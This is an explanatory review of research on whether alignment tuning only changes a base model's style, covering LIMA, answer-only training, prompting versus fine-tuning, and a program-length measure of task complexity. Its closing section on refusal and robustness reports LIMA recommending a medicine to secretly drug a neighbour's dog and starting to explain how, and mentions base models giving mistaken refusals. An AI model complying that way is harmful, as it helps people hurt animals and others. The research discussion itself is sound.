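A base model can start following instructions after training that seems unsuited to that purpose. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned some models on LIMA's answers without the queries, and others on a single kind of task. They compared each one with the same base model fine-tuned on both LIMA's queries and its answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean equal quality.

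| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained only on answers could not learn from their training data which answer belongs to which query, so they must already have been able to match them. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gave the right answer to a query a higher probability than the answer to some other query. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the tuned version 77.4%. The base model could match queries with answers, but it gave the right answers too low a probability to write them.

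The models trained on a single task are harder to explain by style. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose. The model trained on mathematics problems also answered normally, though it often ended answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. The training data contained no general assistant answers, so the models must have learned to answer this way in pre-training. The model trained on chess games was the exception, since almost all of its outputs were chess games.

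Hewitt and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect with three handwritten rules and no training. One rule gradually makes the answer more likely to end, another changes the probabilities of 15 words, and the third penalises repetition. The rules assign their own probability to each possible next word $w$ after the text $x$, and software multiplies it by the base model's:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

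Here $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 50%, "Wax" 30% and "Place" 20%. If the rules make "I" ten times less likely relative to the others, the new probabilities are about 9%, 55% and 36%. Hewitt and colleagues made "I" and some other words less likely. They included "I" because base models often used it to begin a mistaken refusal.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one rule lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. These results show that some useful corrections to a base model are simple enough to write by hand. They are stronger evidence that base and tuned models differ in a simple way than the models' agreement on most words. A weak chess engine could agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, but finding and correcting the other 5% could still be very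 difficult.

But 24.4% is still well below 50%, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. Part of the gain also comes from the penalty on repetition, which resembles the decoding settings that improved Mistral's answers to bare queries. Instruction data in pre-training could also have helped Llama 2. However, training on answers alone worked equally well on OLMo-7B, where this explanation is less likely because the developers did not intentionally include such data.

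### What more tuning data adds

LIMA's results levelled off as the number of examples grew, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found continued improvement in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They fine-tuned models of several sizes from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the score by about the same factor. If that factor were 1.1, a score of 30 with 1,000 examples would become 33 with 2,000 and 36.3 with 4,000.

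The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT's ratings of helpfulness, while Raghavendra and colleagues used standardised tests of particular skills. A model might quickly learn to write answers that a judge likes and still keep improving at mathematics.

Additional examples could help a model use an existing ability more reliably, so improvement with more data doesn't prove that the model learned something new. But Raghavendra and colleagues also report that suitable tuning made models much better at using new knowledge to answer questions that take several steps. This result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that tuning affects only style, which they call "at best, an over-simplification".

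### The same examples in a prompt and in training

Zhao and colleagues, who had compared URIAL with official tuned models, also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They either put randomly chosen SkillMix examples in a base model's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same number of examples. They also fine-tuned it on larger sets, up to all 4,000 examples.

| | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
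|---|---|---|
| First turn, few examples | Nearly identical up to 50 examples | Prompting better with 3 to 30 examples |
| First turn, more examples | Fine-tuning kept improving | Fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt |
| Second turn | Fine-tuning better | Fine-tuning better |

Fine-tuning worked well with very few examples. Training repeatedly on as few as three did not make the model too specialised, although Zhao and colleagues had expected it to.

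The first-turn results support the idea that examples mostly draw out existing behaviour, since prompting did as well as training even though it changes no weights. The two methods differed on the second turn. Mistral became better at follow-up questions as it was trained on more SkillMix examples, and almost caught up with the official tuned model, even though each example has only one query and one answer. It became worse at follow-up questions when the same kind of examples were in its prompt.

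Prompting is a reasonable alternative to fine-tuning for a developer who has only a few good examples and whose users ask single questions. Fine-tuning seems better for conversations. It also removes the need for a long prompt, but the developer has to train the model again to change its behaviour.

### Measuring the information in bits

The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with a quantity: the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a program that can use a model's weights, they write this as

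$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to that model. Length is in bits.

Without a language model, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, because it must interpret the questions and work out the steps. With a good base model, a few lines of code and some examples might be enough. In this version, the hypothesis is that pre-trained models let short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

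No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and measured them. Some programs put examples in the prompt, including a method based on URIAL. Others fine-tuned the model on examples stored in the program, or stored changes to the model's weights. The length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on the true complexity, because a shorter program might exist.

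They counted the Python script and the stored data toward the program's length, but not standard software libraries. They measured the examples' length after compressing them with the language model, so examples the model predicts well add very little.

The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and OLMo 3, with 7 or 32 billion. Most tests used the models as they were before mid-training, which in OLMo 3's case added instructions with answers. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. The script took up at least 2,832 of those bits, leaving less than 200 bytes for compressed examples.

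This is strong evidence that the model had learned most of the necessary mathematics in pre-training. A 3,992-bit program also raised the smaller OLMo 3's English-to-French translation score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

The highest scores took much more information. The smaller OLMo 3 needed about 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K and 25 million for its best on IF-Eval, the test of checkable instructions. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a small set of examples at medium lengths, and stored weights among the longest. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that prompts work well with few examples but soon stop improving.

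Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition also helps reconcile their results with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a short program can be enough for a good score while an even better score needs far more data. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't specify how short the program or how high the score must be, which makes the hypothesis easier to measure but harder to disprove.

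The length of a program also doesn't measure the work of finding it. If a researcher tests thousands of prompts and keeps the best one, only that prompt counts toward the length, so a prompt that contains little information may still have taken a lot of work to find.

### What tuning changed in these models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the tuned versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller OLMo 3. For these models, lengthening a program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. They conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and tuning makes it much easier to reach.

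Tuning also raised the best score any program reached. SmolLM3's maximum rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IF-Eval. These gains don't support the claim that tuning only made existing performance easier to reach, but they don't prove that tuning added ability either, because a longer search might find a better program for the pre-trained model.

The gain is hard to attribute to ordinary alignment tuning, because the tuning data for both model families included examples related to GSM8K and IF-Eval. The comparison also appears to include mid-training, which used 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, in addition to the 37.5 billion used for tuning. A short program can therefore draw a great deal out of a model even if a developer's actual training adds much more.

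### Reasoning models

The hypothesis seems to fit reasoning models less well. Li and colleagues found that a reasoning model and a base model disagreed more as answers went on. To test how much the reasoning model's words matter, they had it write the first few tokens of some or all sentences and had a weaker model finish them. On four difficult tests, mostly of mathematics, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the reasoning model's performance with 30% to 50% less computation.

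A word such as "wait" can lead a model to check a calculation and correct it. Anyone who sorts words into style and content by their appearance would miss this effect, because "wait" looks like style.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis another way, by training only a model's output layer, which turns its final hidden states into scores for possible next tokens. Models trained this way did not do well on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to draw out even when training the output layer alone can't reach it. On OLMo 3, they found programs that were shorter and more accurate than those that changed only the output layer.

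Both results can be true. A base model may already be able to solve many problems with a suitable prompt, while training improves how it searches for and checks solutions. That improvement is more than a change in style.

### Does a successful prompt explain tuning?

When a prompt leads a base model to a correct answer that the prompt doesn't contain, the model must have been able to produce that answer without a change to its weights. But tuning might still have done more than the prompt did, such as adding facts or improving the model on tasks that the experiment didn't cover.

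Two methods can also score the same but have different effects. On Mistral, prompting with SkillMix examples and fine-tuning on them scored almost the same on first turns, and the difference appeared only on second turns.

URIAL did worse than many official tuned models, but that also isn't reliable evidence that alignment does more than set style, because a better prompt might have closed more of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to URIAL's demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B became much better at follow-up questions. The original prompt therefore failed partly because it didn't draw out an ability the model already had.

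Researchers could test whether tuning adds knowledge by training a base model to be an assistant, using examples that include invented facts, and then asking about those facts in new words. The base model could not have learned the facts in pre-training, and no prompt could draw them out without supplying them. Correct answers from the tuned model would therefore show that tuning can add knowledge. Researchers would still need to examine a developer's data to learn how much its own tuning had added.

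### Refusal, honesty and robustness

Most of these experiments measured helpfulness or task performance, but an assistant also has to decline harmful requests, admit what it doesn't know and behave reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their models as "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with research on AI safety.

Style covers how a model words a refusal, not whether it refuses. LIMA's training data included only 13 examples with harmful or toxic queries. The model responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive queries it was tested on, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a medicine and began explaining how to give it.

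LIMA learned from a few examples what a refusal looks like, but it did not learn to recognise every request that called for one. The base model may already have had the knowledge to do so, in which case better examples could have drawn it out. Refusal would then fit the claim that tuning needs little information, but not the claim that tuning changes only style. Research from 2025 also found that tuning a model on a particular style can change how safe its answers are.

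Honesty can be divided in a similar way. A demonstration can show a model how to write "I'm not sure", but the model also has to use those words when it is likely to be wrong. If it copies them into every answer, it sounds modest without being more honest. The studies of LIMA, answer-only training and task complexity did not test this directly. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with warm tuning is a reason for caution, because a change meant to affect only tone made models less accurate.

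Robustness depends on how a model behaves over many attempts, so a single good answer can't establish it. Suppose a base model responds safely to a malicious request 60% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be safe, but only an 8% chance that all five will be. Picking the best of five answers would make this model look almost perfectly safe, even though it responds unsafely 40% of the time.

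Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a poor answer. Tuned models, such as Mistral's, are also less sensitive to decoding settings. Making good behaviour dependable is a large part of what tuning does for users, even when a base model can sometimes produce the same answer.
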